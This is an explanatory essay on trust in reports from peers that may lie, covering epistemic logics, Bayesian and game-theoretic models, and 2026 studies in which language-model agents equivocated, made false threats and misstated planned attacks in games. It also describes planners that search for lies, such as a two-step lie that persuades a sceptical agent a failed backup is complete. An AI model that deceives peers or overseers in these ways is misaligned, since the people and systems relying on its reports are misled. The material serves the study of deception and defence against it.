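Suppose there are three possible situations. In the first, the White House is safe and the tweet is about a wedding. In the second, which is the actual one, the White House is safe but the tweet falsely reports explosions. In the third, the tweet correctly reports explosions. The tweet is trustworthy in a situation if it matches the facts there. Anyone who reads about explosions can rule out the first situation. Readers who trust the tweet also set aside the second, where it is false, so they believe there were explosions. Readers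 who don't trust it consider both the second and third situations possible.

This approach treats contradictory reports differently. Suppose the agent trusts two peers, and one says the backup is complete while the other says it failed. There is no situation in which both reports are trustworthy, so the agent again believes every statement. But the cause is now visible, because the agent trusts two sources that cannot both be right. It will believe the backup failed if it stops trusting the first peer, believe the backup is complete if it stops trusting the second, and have no opinion if it trusts neither.

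The order of the reports no longer matters either, because an axiom of Jiang and colleagues' logic makes announcing one set of data and then another equivalent to announcing both together. The agent still has to decide which peer to stop trusting, and Jiang and colleagues put the procedure for this decision outside the scope of their work.

### Keeping the contradiction

An agent could also record that the reports conflict and put off deciding between them. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because anything follows from a contradiction. Paraconsistent logics drop that principle. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) combines one such logic with the logic of announcements.

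Some logics allow a claim to be true, false or both, where "both" means that the agent has conflicting information about the claim, not that reality is contradictory. If the claim is that a backup is complete, there are three possible states: complete, incomplete and contradictory. When a peer announces that the backup is complete, the agent considers only the complete and contradictory states possible. When another peer announces that it is incomplete, only the contradictory state remains. The agent now believes both reports, but the contradiction doesn't make it believe every other claim, so it can still reason normally about how much disk space is left or which files changed.

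A check can settle the contradiction, but further announcements cannot. If a peer now announces that the backup is complete and that there is no contradiction about it, the agent loses its last arrows and believes everything after all. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch were inspired by Coup, a card game in which players lie about the cards they hold and others can challenge them to show one. They treat showing a card as a different kind of action from making a claim about it, because showing it replaces the contradictory value with a definite one. Inspecting the server would do the same for the backup. They also sketch a recovery by plausibility upgrade, which needs no inspection, but leave its details to later work.

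Keeping both reports seems the most suitable treatment when the agent can check them and waiting would do little harm. The agent retains the fact that two peers disagreed, which the sceptical and revising agents lose, and so has a reason to investigate before deleting anything. If it can't check, it remains stuck with both reports. The logic also doesn't identify who caused the conflict. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch note that in one version of the model, a lie is indistinguishable from an error or a malfunction.

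### Planning what to say

A speaker who knows which rule a listener follows can work out in advance what to tell it. An epistemic planner is a program that does this by search. It starts from a model of what everyone believes, applies each available announcement to it, including lies, and checks whether any result gives the listener the intended beliefs. If none does, it applies a further announcement to each result.

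Suppose a planner's goal is to make an agent believe that a failed backup is complete. One announcement is enough if the agent has no opinion. One is also enough for a revising agent, whatever it believed before. A sceptical agent that believes the backup failed won't change its mind when told "complete", so the planner has to find the two-step lie.

A speaker often doesn't know what the listener already believes. In van Ditmarsch's model of lies to a sceptical agent, the liar knows that it is lying but can't tell from the announcement whether the listener accepted it, so it considers both outcomes possible. The liar can be certain that a plan will succeed only if the plan reaches the goal in both cases. A plain lie doesn't guarantee this when the listener may already hold the opposite belief, but the two-step lie does, provided that the listener accepts the opening suggestion.

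The hackers in Jiang and colleagues' example could have made a similar calculation. Anyone who knew beforehand what the tweet would say also knew that readers who trusted the Associated Press would soon expect the economy to decline. Those readers could not have predicted this, because they didn't yet know the tweet's contents.

Developers could run the same search defensively, to find out whether any sequence of false reports from one peer would convince an agent that deleting the originals is safe. The computation required may limit this, because the number of actions for sceptical listeners roughly doubles with each additional listener, and each announcement can enlarge the model. Van Ditmarsch doesn't settle how hard it is in general to evaluate statements in his logics. Jiang and colleagues give an algorithm for the trust-based logic whose running time grows only polynomially, but it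 checks whether a given statement holds in a given model and doesn't search for plans.

### Trust without degrees or history

All of these agents either accept an announcement or reject it. Van Ditmarsch notes as a limitation of his approach that hearing a claim repeatedly, or from several peers, doesn't strengthen an agent's belief in it. A plausibility order ranks states but doesn't measure the distance between them. An agent that ranks "complete" first may be almost certain or only lean that way, and it should delete the originals only if it is almost certain. Li and van Eijck use probabilities to define a weaker kind of belief, which an agent holds when it gives a claim a probability above 0.5, but this still treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

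In van Ditmarsch's logics, peers also can't earn or lose trust. An agent can catch a lie but doesn't become more careful afterwards, and he suggests further research on adding a record of past lies. Without one, an agent with no opinion about today's backup will believe a peer that lied about the last nine backups as readily as a peer that was right about all of them.

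## How far should one report from a possible liar move a belief?

Odds and likelihood ratios can represent how likely a peer is to be lying, which the logics of announcements leave out. Let q be the probability that the peer is a deceiver, which says "complete" whatever it has seen on the backup server. Otherwise the peer is honest, and its report is correct with probability r.

If the backup is complete, an honest peer says "complete" with probability r and a deceiver says it for certain, so the agent hears it with probability (1 − q)r + q. If the backup is incomplete, an honest peer says "complete" only by mistake, with probability 1 − r, but a deceiver still says it for certain. The agent then hears it with probability (1 − q)(1 − r) + q. Dividing the first probability by the second gives:

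likelihood ratio = [(1 − q)r + q] / [(1 − q)(1 − r) + q]

With q = 0.1 and r = 0.95, the likelihood ratio is 0.955/0.145, or about 6.6, so an agent that starts at even odds ends with a credence of 0.87. If the agent could rule out deception, the ratio would be 19 and the credence 0.95. The possibility of deception hardly changes the numerator, which was already close to 1, but it nearly triples the denominator, from 0.05 to 0.145.

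| Probability of a deceiver (q) | Likelihood ratio, with r = 0.95 | Ceiling (1/q) | Credence after the report, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | none | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 100 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The ratio cannot exceed 1/q, because the top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least q. It reaches this limit when the peer always observes correctly (r = 1). When q is 0.1, increasing r from 0.95 to 1 raises the ratio from 6.6 to 10.

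This limits what the agent can do based on one report. Suppose it will delete the originals only if its credence is at least 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If the report's likelihood ratio is at most 10, the agent must already have odds of at least 9.9 to 1, or a credence of about 0.91, before the report.

A report of "failed" keeps its full strength as evidence because this deceiver never says "failed". The report must come from an honest peer, and it favors an incomplete backup by a ratio of 19. The agent can use this asymmetry only if it knows which way the peer would lie, which depends on the peer's motives.

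### Messages that make their source suspect

The report is also evidence about whether the peer is a deceiver. When a backup is equally likely to have succeeded or failed, an honest peer says "complete" half the time and a deceiver always does, so hearing "complete" raises the probability that the peer is a deceiver from 0.1 to 0.18. On a server where only 5% of backups succeed, an honest peer would say "complete" 9.5% of the time, and the same report raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.54.

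Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a general theory of this effect. Their agent has a description of how a source produces its messages, but trusts the description only to some degree. With the remaining probability, it thinks the messages come from some other process. After a message, it revises its trust and then takes a weighted average:

new credence = new trust × (credence if the description is right) + (1 − new trust) × (credence if the other process is at work)

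In the unreliable server example, the agent's trust that the peer is honest falls from 0.9 to 0.46. A report known to be honest would have raised the agent's credence from 0.05 to 0.5, and one known to come from a deceiver would have left it at 0.05. The average weighted by the updated trust is 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.05, or about 0.26. The likelihood ratio of 6.6 gives the same result. Trust rises when the message is more probable from an honest peer than from a deceiver, and falls when it is less probable.

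Noor and Yang compare two texts asking for money, one from a family member and one from an acquaintance. The first makes you worry about your relative, while the second makes you suspect a scam. The two requests might have the same likelihood ratio for real need, but an acquaintance so rarely asks for money that a scam is the more likely explanation for the second.

In the backup case, suppose honest peers add a handwritten note that they have checked every file after 9.5% of complete backups and 0.5% of incomplete ones, so the ratio is again 19. If one peer in ten is a deceiver that always adds the note, the ratio drops to 1.8. The ratio for the ordinary message "complete", which was also 19 among honest peers, fell only to 6.6.

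An agent that completely trusts the description would treat the note and the ordinary message alike, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. Noor and Yang call this property homogeneity. They prove that an agent that lacks it, but meets their other conditions for Bayesian updating, behaves exactly as if it were applying Bayes' rule with some doubt about the source. Discounting a surprising message can therefore be rational. They also cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects acted as though they did not completely trust the description of their information.

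If the peer is in fact honest, guarding against a false "complete" makes the agent underestimate, on average, how likely a backup is to be complete. Starting at even odds with q = 0.1, the agent moves to 0.87 when it hears "complete" and to 0.05 when it hears "failed". It hears each report half the time, so its credence averages 0.46, although half the backups are complete.

The theory assumes that the other process stays fixed when the description of the source changes. Noor and Yang point out that this assumption can fail with a strategic sender, who will switch messages if the listener starts reading them differently. The theory also covers only what an agent believes after a single message.

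### A peer that always says the opposite

The deceiver in the formula ignores the facts, but the reports of a peer that checks the server and then says the opposite of what it believes still depend on them. If its observations are right 95% of the time, it says "complete" after 5% of complete backups and 95% of incomplete ones, a likelihood ratio of 1/19. An agent that has identified such a peer can reverse its reports and learn as much from them as from an honest peer's.

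Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, classify sources by how their reports change a listener's confidence. A truth-teller's report raises it to certainty. A randomizer's report, which is in effect a coin flip, leaves it unchanged, and a report from a source worse than a randomizer lowers it.

Until the agent identifies it, a peer that reverses every report does more harm than one that always says "complete". If a peer is equally likely to be honest or to reverse every report, its report has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. If the peer is instead equally likely to be honest or to always say "complete", the ratio is still 1.9.

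Reversal also requires a question with only two possible answers. If a peer falsely names one of 15 files as the corrupt one, the agent can rule out that file but still has 14 to consider. Reversal fails when the peer tells the truth, as the traveller to Pinsk did.

### What to assume about a stranger

The agent also needs a value of q for a peer it has never dealt with. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether a hearer needs reasons for trust. Hume held in his 1748 essay on miracles that testimony has no inherent connection with the facts, and that we believe witnesses because experience has shown that what they say is usually true. On his view, a hearer therefore needs positive reasons for trust. Reid replied in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. He called the second tendency the principle of credulity, and held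 that it is strongest in children and that experience of deceit later restrains it. If people believed only what they had found reasons to believe, Reid argued, they would have to reject nearly everything they were told.

According to Reid, the agent should start with q near 0 and raise q when it sees signs of deceit. With q = 0.01, a report of "complete" raises the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.94.

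On Hume's view, the agent needs experience of this peer, or of others like it, to justify a low q. It is less clear what an agent without such experience should do. It could leave its belief unchanged, which amounts to setting q to 1, or it could treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a single report, only the average value of q matters, because the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio are both linear in q. Under the second option that average is 0.5, and the agent's credence rises to 0.65.

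Some modern proposals for unknown sources come close to that figure. Bovens and Hartmann consider a listener who knows only that a source is better than a coin flip and less than perfect. They suggest averaging over all such sources, which moves a credence of 0.5 to 0.69. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, consider assuming that an unknown source is right with probability 0.66. They argue that people would not bother to communicate if others weren't right more often than wrong. This reason comes from experience, as Hume demanded, but it allows a hearer to trust a stranger they know nothing about, as Reid did.

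A report is a weaker reason to change a belief when the speaker can gain by lying. In the experiment with cell values, more than half of the reports were false, so 0.66 would have been too high an estimate of the chance that a report was true.

The dispute matters most for unlikely claims. If the agent's credence that the backup is complete is 0.05, a report that it is complete raises this to 0.46 with Reid's q of 0.01, but only to 0.09 with an average q of 0.5. Hume said that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous still. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio makes this more precise, since it implies that a single report can make a claim more likely than not only if the claim's prior odds were greater than q.

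### Updating belief and trust together

An agent that can't check a report may still use the report's content to judge how trustworthy the peer is. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, the listener may become slightly more open to the idea and much less trusting of the stranger. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this belief-based updating. Outcome-based updating compares past reports with what turned out to be true.

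The best-known rule of this kind comes from Laputa, a model of inquirers exchanging reports that Staffan Angere developed with the philosopher Erik Olsson. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, uses it to simulate group discussion. Each agent has a credence P in the claim and a probability distribution over the source's reliability x, which is the probability that the source's report is correct, whether the claim is true or false. A reliability of 0.5 is a coin flip, and anything lower means that the source is usually wrong. Let T be the average of this distribution. After a report that the claim is true:

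new credence = TP / [TP + (1 − T)(1 − P)]

The agent also multiplies the weight it gives to each possible reliability x by:

[xP + (1 − x)(1 − P)] / [TP + (1 − T)(1 − P)]

The numerator of this second fraction is the probability that a source with reliability x would have made the report, given what the agent believed beforehand. If the agent doubts the claim, the fraction is larger for unreliable sources, so the report makes the agent think the source is more likely to be unreliable.

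Suppose the agent's credence that the backup is complete is 0.2, and its distribution for the peer's reliability is Beta(7,3), which has a mean of 0.7. An agent that started with no idea of the peer's reliability would have this distribution after seeing six correct reports and two wrong ones. The peer now reports "complete". The probability that the backup is complete and the peer reports correctly is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probability that the backup is incomplete and the peer reports wrongly is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The agent's new credence is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37.

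The agent can't see whether this report was correct, so in effect it counts the report as 0.37 of a success and 0.63 of a failure. A success would change the distribution to Beta(8,3), with an average of 8/11, and a failure would change it to Beta(7,4), with an average of 7/11. Weighting these averages by 0.37 and 0.63 gives an expected reliability of 0.67. The agent now believes the claim more but trusts the peer less. If the peer had said "failed", as the agent expected, its expected reliability would have risen to 0.72.

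### How an honest peer loses the agent's trust

This way of judging sources goes wrong when the agent's own belief is false. Suppose the backup is complete, but an earlier lie has left the agent with a credence of only 0.05 that it is. An honest peer inspects the server several times and says "complete" each time. The agent begins with the Beta(2,1) distribution that Hahn and colleagues use, which has a mean of 0.67.

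| Reports of "complete" | Credence under Olsson's rule | Expected reliability of the peer | Credence if the agent tracks belief and trust jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.67 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.52 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.43 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.37 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.31 | 0.208 |

After two true reports, the agent thinks the peer is wrong more often than right. It therefore treats the third report as evidence *against* a complete backup, and after the fourth its belief is further from the truth than when it started.

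The last column of the table shows that Bayes' rule doesn't require this. Olsson's rule stores credence and trust separately, so it loses the connection between them. After the first report, either the backup is complete and the peer was right, or the backup is incomplete and the peer was wrong. An agent that tracks these pairs also grows suspicious, but each further report still raises its credence. Von Sydow and colleagues call users of Olsson's rule "naive" Bayesians, partly because these users apply it one report at a time.

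The separation also makes the order of reports matter. Starting from the earlier values of 0.2 and Beta(7,3), an agent that hears "complete" and then "failed" ends with a belief of 0.223, while one that hears them in the reverse order ends at 0.215. An agent that kept its trust fixed, or tracked the pairs, would return to exactly 0.2.

### What happens in groups

Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents considering a single claim. The agents occasionally received evidence from the world that was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. Once they were more than 80% sure, they could tell their neighbours that the claim was true or false. Some groups used Olsson's rule, and others always assumed that a source had a 66% chance of being right. To separate the effect of communication from that of the updating rule, the researchers gave each agent a "shadow" that received the same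 evidence from the world but heard nothing from other agents.

After 50 rounds, the agents that adjusted their trust were about as accurate as those that never tried to judge their sources. The rules differed more in how far they split the groups. Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if at least one agent had a credence above 0.999 and another below 0.001. Among the shadow groups, whose agents never talked to one another, some that adjusted their trust met this test but none with fixed trust did, so adjusting trust can divide agents even without communication. Communication increased polarisation further, and the effect grew with group size, even though all the agents were trying only to be accurate.

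The same report can move two agents that use Olsson's rule in opposite directions if one trusts the source and the other has come to expect it to be wrong. Olsson notes in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* that Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel also found polarisation to be very robust in Laputa.

Groups that communicated polarised even when trust was fixed, and in Hahn and colleagues' simulations communication had a far larger effect than the updating rule. These results therefore don't show that belief-based updating is the main cause of division. Better evidence from the world reduced polarisation, and in some conditions adjusting trust made agents more accurate. The agents assumed that their sources were independent, so they counted the same evidence more than once when it reached them through several neighbours.

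Earlier work had tested Olsson's rule on agents with a single source. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) compared strategies for estimating the quality of evidence and found conditions in which none of them helps. One difficulty is that agents who start out trusting a source that is usually wrong tend to end up believing its false claims, even though the rule allows for such sources. The rule did somewhat better than fixed trust when the agents already knew how often claims of that kind are true.

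Whether adjusting trust helps also depends on how long the agents have. Von Sydow and colleagues followed groups of 50 agents over 50 rounds, with a claim that was always true. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, communicating agents that adjusted their trust approached the truth fastest at first. Those with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the trust-adjusting groups had split into opposing camps. When the evidence was right 90% of the time, no such camps formed, and the agents that adjusted their trust kept their lead.

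Von Sydow and colleagues didn't run their simulations long enough to check, but they expect that isolated agents with fixed trust would eventually do best, because feedback between belief and trust can't trap such agents. The researchers also disagreed about what their results mean. An agent that must decide quickly whether a tiger is in the forest may gain more from early confidence than it loses from the risk of lasting error. Early confidence is less likely to be worth that risk for an agent about to delete the only copies of some files.

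At least one language model adjusts its beliefs and trust in a similar way. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-5.6-luna with questions about invented places, such as which of two canal locks had opened first. The model saw six conflicting records, another analyst's past accuracy and, in some cases, that analyst's answer. The researchers then added contrary records until the model changed its answer. They measured the analyst's influence by comparing how many added records this took with and without the analyst's answer.

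Caticha and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian rule under which an agent trusts a source more when they agree and moves its belief away from what a distrusted source reports. The model's belief moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. In a separate experiment on matters of opinion, its trust in another agent moved in the predicted direction in 86% of 712 measurements.

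The rule is optimal for one learner with one teacher, but when Caticha and colleagues simulated populations of 400 agents that all used it, the agents split into two camps that distrusted each other. These agents were simple mathematical learners, and Caticha and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether groups of language models would divide in the same way.

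## What does the speaker's motive tell the listener?

So far, we have taken the probability that a peer is a deceiver as given and assumed that a deceiver says "complete" out of habit. Both depend on what the peer gains if the agent believes it. Suppose a peer needs disk space for its own job. It gets the space if the agent deletes the originals, so it has a reason to say "complete" whether or not the backup is complete. A peer whose own files are among the originals has a reason to avoid a false "complete", because the agent would then delete those files without a complete backup.

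The agent should ask whether the peer would have said the same thing if the report were false. Suppose the peer always reads the server correctly and says "complete" after every complete backup. If it also says "complete" after one in ten failed backups, its report has a likelihood ratio of 10. If it does so after half of failed backups, the ratio is 2.

The motive also shows which way the peer would lie, and so which of its reports the listener can mostly trust. The peer that wants disk space has no reason to report a complete backup as failed, since that would delay the deletion.

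### When a lie pays

A speaker with a motive to lie gains from lying only if the listener acts on the lie, and may lose something if the listener doesn't. The simple payoffs in van Ditmarsch and colleagues' coin version of Liar's Dice, where only the speaker sees the toss, show how this works.

Each player stakes 1 euro on a coin toss. If the speaker says "tails", it loses its euro. If it says "heads", it adds another euro to the stake, and the listener either passes or challenges. If the listener passes, the speaker wins 1 euro. If the listener challenges, the speaker wins 2 euros if the coin landed heads and loses 2 euros if it landed tails.

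Suppose the coin lands tails. An honest speaker loses 1 euro for certain. A liar wins 1 euro if the listener passes and loses 2 if the listener challenges, so lying is better only if the listener passes more than a third of the time. More generally, let G be how much better a liar does than an honest speaker when the listener acts on the lie, and C how much worse when the listener doesn't. Lying is better only if the listener acts on the lie with probability above C/(G + C). In this game G is 2 and C is 1.

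How often the listener challenges a claim of heads depends in turn on how often the speaker lies. If the speaker never lied, the listener would do best never to challenge, and lying would become profitable. If the speaker lied after every tails, half its claims of heads would be false, and the listener would do best to challenge them all. If the speaker lies after a third of tails and the listener challenges two thirds of the claims, neither player can gain by changing its behaviour.

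The speaker then wins a third of a euro per round on average. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues write that a speaker who stayed honest against this listener would get only a sixth, but their payoff table gives a third, the same as for lying. The speaker's advantage comes from being *able* to lie. A listener that knew the speaker was honest would always pass, and the speaker would break even on average. Because the listener can't know the speaker is honest, it often challenges, and it loses 2 euros each time the claim is true.

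The peer that wants disk space may face no penalty for a false report. In that case C is 0, and any chance of being believed makes the lie worthwhile.

### Reports that cost nothing

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send, don't bind the speaker and can't be verified. If one party gains exactly what the other loses, cheap talk conveys nothing useful, because the listener expects the speaker to say whatever would hurt it.

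Cheap talk works well when a liar would gain nothing. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) describes villagers who each know privately what a hunt would cost them. The hunt is worth 1 to each villager, but only if everyone takes part. Without communication nobody hunts, because each villager doubts that all the others will. If each villager first announces whether their cost is at most 1, and they hunt only if everyone says yes, the hunt takes place whenever it would benefit them all. Villagers have no reason to lie, whether their cost is above or below 1.

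Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases in between, where the speaker and the listener want similar but not identical things. To fit their model to the example, suppose the backup is still running. The share of files it has copied, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The peer sees x, and the agent has to choose what share y of the originals to delete. The agent wants y to equal x, because deleting more loses files and deleting less wastes space. The peer wants a little more space than is safe, so it wants y to equal x + b, and the agent knows b. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between y and what it wanted. (This makes deleting too much no worse than deleting too little, which is unrealistic for files but keeps the algebra short.)

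The agent can't rely on exact reports here, because each correction it makes gives the peer a reason to exaggerate more. If b is 0.1 and the agent believed exact figures, a peer that saw 0.4 would report 0.5. If the agent expected this and subtracted 0.1, the peer would add 0.2 instead.

But a vaguer report can survive. Suppose the peer says only "low" or "high", depending on whether x is below or above some cut c. After "low", x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to c, so the agent does best to choose the middle, c/2. After "high", it chooses (1 + c)/2. The peer will use the two words as the agent expects only if, when x is exactly c, it doesn't care which one it says. It wants y to be c + b, so that value must lie halfway between the agent's two choices:

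c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, so the agent learns only whether the share is below or above that. It deletes 15% of the originals if the share is below the cut and 65% if it is above.

The peer tells the truth here because the only lie available is too big. If it sees 0.2, it wants the agent to choose 0.3. An honest "low" leads the agent to choose 0.15, which is 0.15 away from what the peer wants, while a false "high" leads it to choose 0.65, which is 0.35 away. The peer would exaggerate slightly if the way the agent interprets its messages allowed that.

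When b is 1/4 or more, the formula puts the cut at 0 or below, so no two-word language works. The peer would say "high" whatever it saw, so the agent would learn nothing. Smaller biases allow finer distinctions. Dean derives that a language with n messages is possible only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. The typical error in the table is the square root of the agent's average squared error.

| Peer's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Where the cuts fall | Agent's typical error |
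|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |

In every row, each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. The agent therefore gets more precise information when little has been copied than when a lot has, because the peer has no wish to fake a low figure.

A rational listener that knows the speaker's motive still lacks some information, but it isn't systematically misled. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, go further and say that deception is impossible when both sides reason this way. When the agent hears "high", it chooses 0.65, which is the average true share in those cases. It can still be badly wrong on a given day. If the true share x is 0.35, for example, it deletes 30% of the files before the backup has copied them.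 But these errors go in both directions and cancel out on average.

The peer also loses from not being believed. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), the agent's average loss is the uncertainty that remains after the message, and the peer's is the same amount plus b², where b is the peer's bias. With b = 0.1, the agent loses about 0.031 and the peer about 0.041. If the peer could guarantee exact reports, the agent's loss would fall to 0 and the peer's to 0.01. So even a biased peer may welcome a way to prove what it says.

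For every value of b there is also an equilibrium in which messages mean nothing, because the agent ignores them and the peer has no reason to choose them carefully. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) gives a reason to expect the informative equilibrium instead. When b = 0.1, an agent that ignores its peer deletes half the originals. A peer that sees that nothing has been copied wants only a tenth of them deleted, so it would rather the agent knew the truth and deleted none. It therefore has a strong incentive to find a way to tell the agent that nothing has been copied. In the two-message equilibrium the agent deletes 15%, which this peer prefers to none, so it no longer has that incentive.

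### Honest speakers and naive listeners

The cheap-talk model assumes that every speaker says whatever serves it best and that every listener knows this. Real groups are probably more mixed.

Some peers may be honest by disposition. Ottaviani and Squintani describe a model by Morgan and Stocken (2003) in which the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is biased. Low reports are exact in this model, and only high ones are coarse. If an unbiased peer says that 20% of the files are copied, the agent can take the figure at face value, because a biased peer would not want to report so low a figure.

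Ottaviani and Squintani assume that a fraction α of listeners are naive and take every report literally, while the rest know the speaker's strategy. The speaker can't tell which kind it is talking to. If the scale has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reports x + b/α.

Suppose b is 0.1 and half the listeners are naive. The peer then adds 0.2 to the truth, so when it sees 0.4 it reports 0.6. A strategic listener subtracts 0.2 and correctly chooses 0.4, while a naive one chooses 0.6. The peer wants 0.5, so the strategic listener's choice is 0.1 too low for it and the naive listener's is 0.1 too high. Exaggerating further would make the strategic listener's choice better for the peer and the naive listener's worse by the same amount, so the peer stops at 0.6.

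The naive listeners in this example are deceived, and their mistakes let the strategic listeners work out the exact figure. If every listener corrected for exaggeration, the peer would lose nothing by exaggerating more, and its figures would become meaningless.

The peer can't report a share above 1, which would mean that more than 100% of the files are copied. Near that limit, it sends the same message for several different shares, so listeners can't work out the exact one. The peer exaggerates more when fewer listeners are naive, so this problem starts at a lower share. If a quarter of them are naive, it would have to add 0.4 to the true share. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching naive listeners to be wary can reduce the information that reports convey, whereas reducing the speaker's bias increases it.

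They cite experiments in which people's behavior fit this model better than the fully rational one. Speakers inflated their messages and deceived some listeners, but listeners still learned more than the fully rational model predicts. Messages at the top of the scale were less informative than low ones.

Lying costs, such as penalties, technical obstacles or moral objections, have much the same effect as a naive audience because they give the speaker a reason to stop exaggerating at some point. In the model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009), speakers again exaggerate, and how much their messages reveal depends on the size of these costs.

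The speaker may also not know the facts. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) adds to the cheap-talk model a speaker that may be uninformed, which corresponds to a bluffing peer. The paper shows that in some circumstances the listener does better when it is unsure whether the speaker knows anything.

### What language-model agents do when deception pays

These models assume that the speaker works out which statement serves it best. Whether language-model agents do this has to be tested. The agent in the cell-value experiment misreported when it could gain by doing so, and two studies from 2026 look at richer games.

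In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, play a text version of the game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or ejecting all the impostors. The impostors win by secretly killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the surviving players talk for three rounds, then vote on whom to eject. The researchers ran 100 games in each of 11 set-ups, with four to eight players.

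Of the statements classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Only 2.2% stated something false, and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact. The rest were unclassifiable. An agent that watched only for false statements would have missed nearly all of the deceptive ones.

The players made few factual claims. About 98% of what they said was directive, such as proposing where to look next. Impostors asserted facts more often than crewmates did (in 1.7% of their statements, against 0.5%), as one would expect of players who need alibis. But the game provides little evidence about how often a model lies when its role requires it to report something.

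Deceptive talk was more frequent in games with more ejections, with a correlation of 0.56 for equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind, which may explain part of the correlation. No kind of deception reliably predicted who won.

Another model, Gemini, assigned the labels. It agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, while the two humans agreed with each other on 73%. But the coders were judging the wording, and crewmates' statements received deception labels too. Milkowski and Weninger point out that vague wording can come from a player that is unsure, or from training that rewards hedging.

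The other study compares what agents said with what they did, which avoids having to judge tone. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, put 20 agents running on gpt-5-mini in a network where each had about five neighbours. For up to 40 turns, the agents built industry and weapons and could attack a neighbour to take its industry. Their production and weapons also used up a shared environment, and everyone lost if it ran out. In most runs, each agent could tell its neighbours whom it would attack next turn, if anyone. The researchers checked about 18,700 of these declarations against what the agent then did.

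When the instructions didn't mention lying, 44% of declarations didn't match the agent's action on the next turn. When the instructions explicitly allowed lying, 65% didn't match. Most of the increase came from declarations that named one target before the agent attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34% of all declarations. Agents also often threatened attacks they didn't make. (Bhandary and colleagues call this a bluff, but this report uses the word differently.) Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of declarations.

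Some of the mismatches are sincere changes of plan. This measure counts an agent as lying even if it meant to attack and then changed its mind, which it could have good reason to do in a game where everyone's forces change every turn. The rate of lying is therefore probably below 44%, by an unknown amount. But sincere changes of plan would not obviously become more common when the instructions permit lying, so the rise to 65% is better evidence of deliberate deception than either figure alone.

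The low rate of broken promises is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all declarations, and agents that seldom promised peace would have had few promises to break. The figures for threats are clearer. With lying allowed, at most 35% of declarations were honest and at least 63% were false threats, so at least 64% of announced attacks didn't happen as announced. A neighbour that took such a threat literally would usually have prepared for the wrong action.

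Even so, the declarations helped preserve the shared environment, which ran out in 40% of runs without them and 7% of runs with them. They did not protect individual agents. With declarations, the number of attacks rose slightly, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

Bhandary and colleagues also tested reputation memory, a summary of how often each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions. It left the overall mismatch rate about the same but made attacks after a promise of peace rarer. The share of runs in which the environment ran out fell from 13% to 0%. An agent with a visible record has a reason to keep its word, but it may also do so to make a later lie more believable. In this game the record seems to have discouraged only the most blatant kind of deception, which was already rare.

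Neither study varied how much an agent gained from a successful lie, so neither directly tests the threshold C/(G + C). Bhandary and colleagues changed the agents' permission to lie and what they knew about one another, and Milkowski and Weninger compared roles. But Taylor and Bergen (2025), whom Bhandary and colleagues cite, found that language models playing simple games misrepresented their intended actions when this gave them an advantage, without being told to.

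## How much is agreement among several peers worth?

Suppose the agent asks three peers about the backup, and all three say it is complete. As before, each peer has a 10% chance of being a deceiver that always says "complete", and a peer that isn't a deceiver is right 95% of the time, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 6.6. The combined likelihood ratio of the three reports depends on how the peers came to agree.

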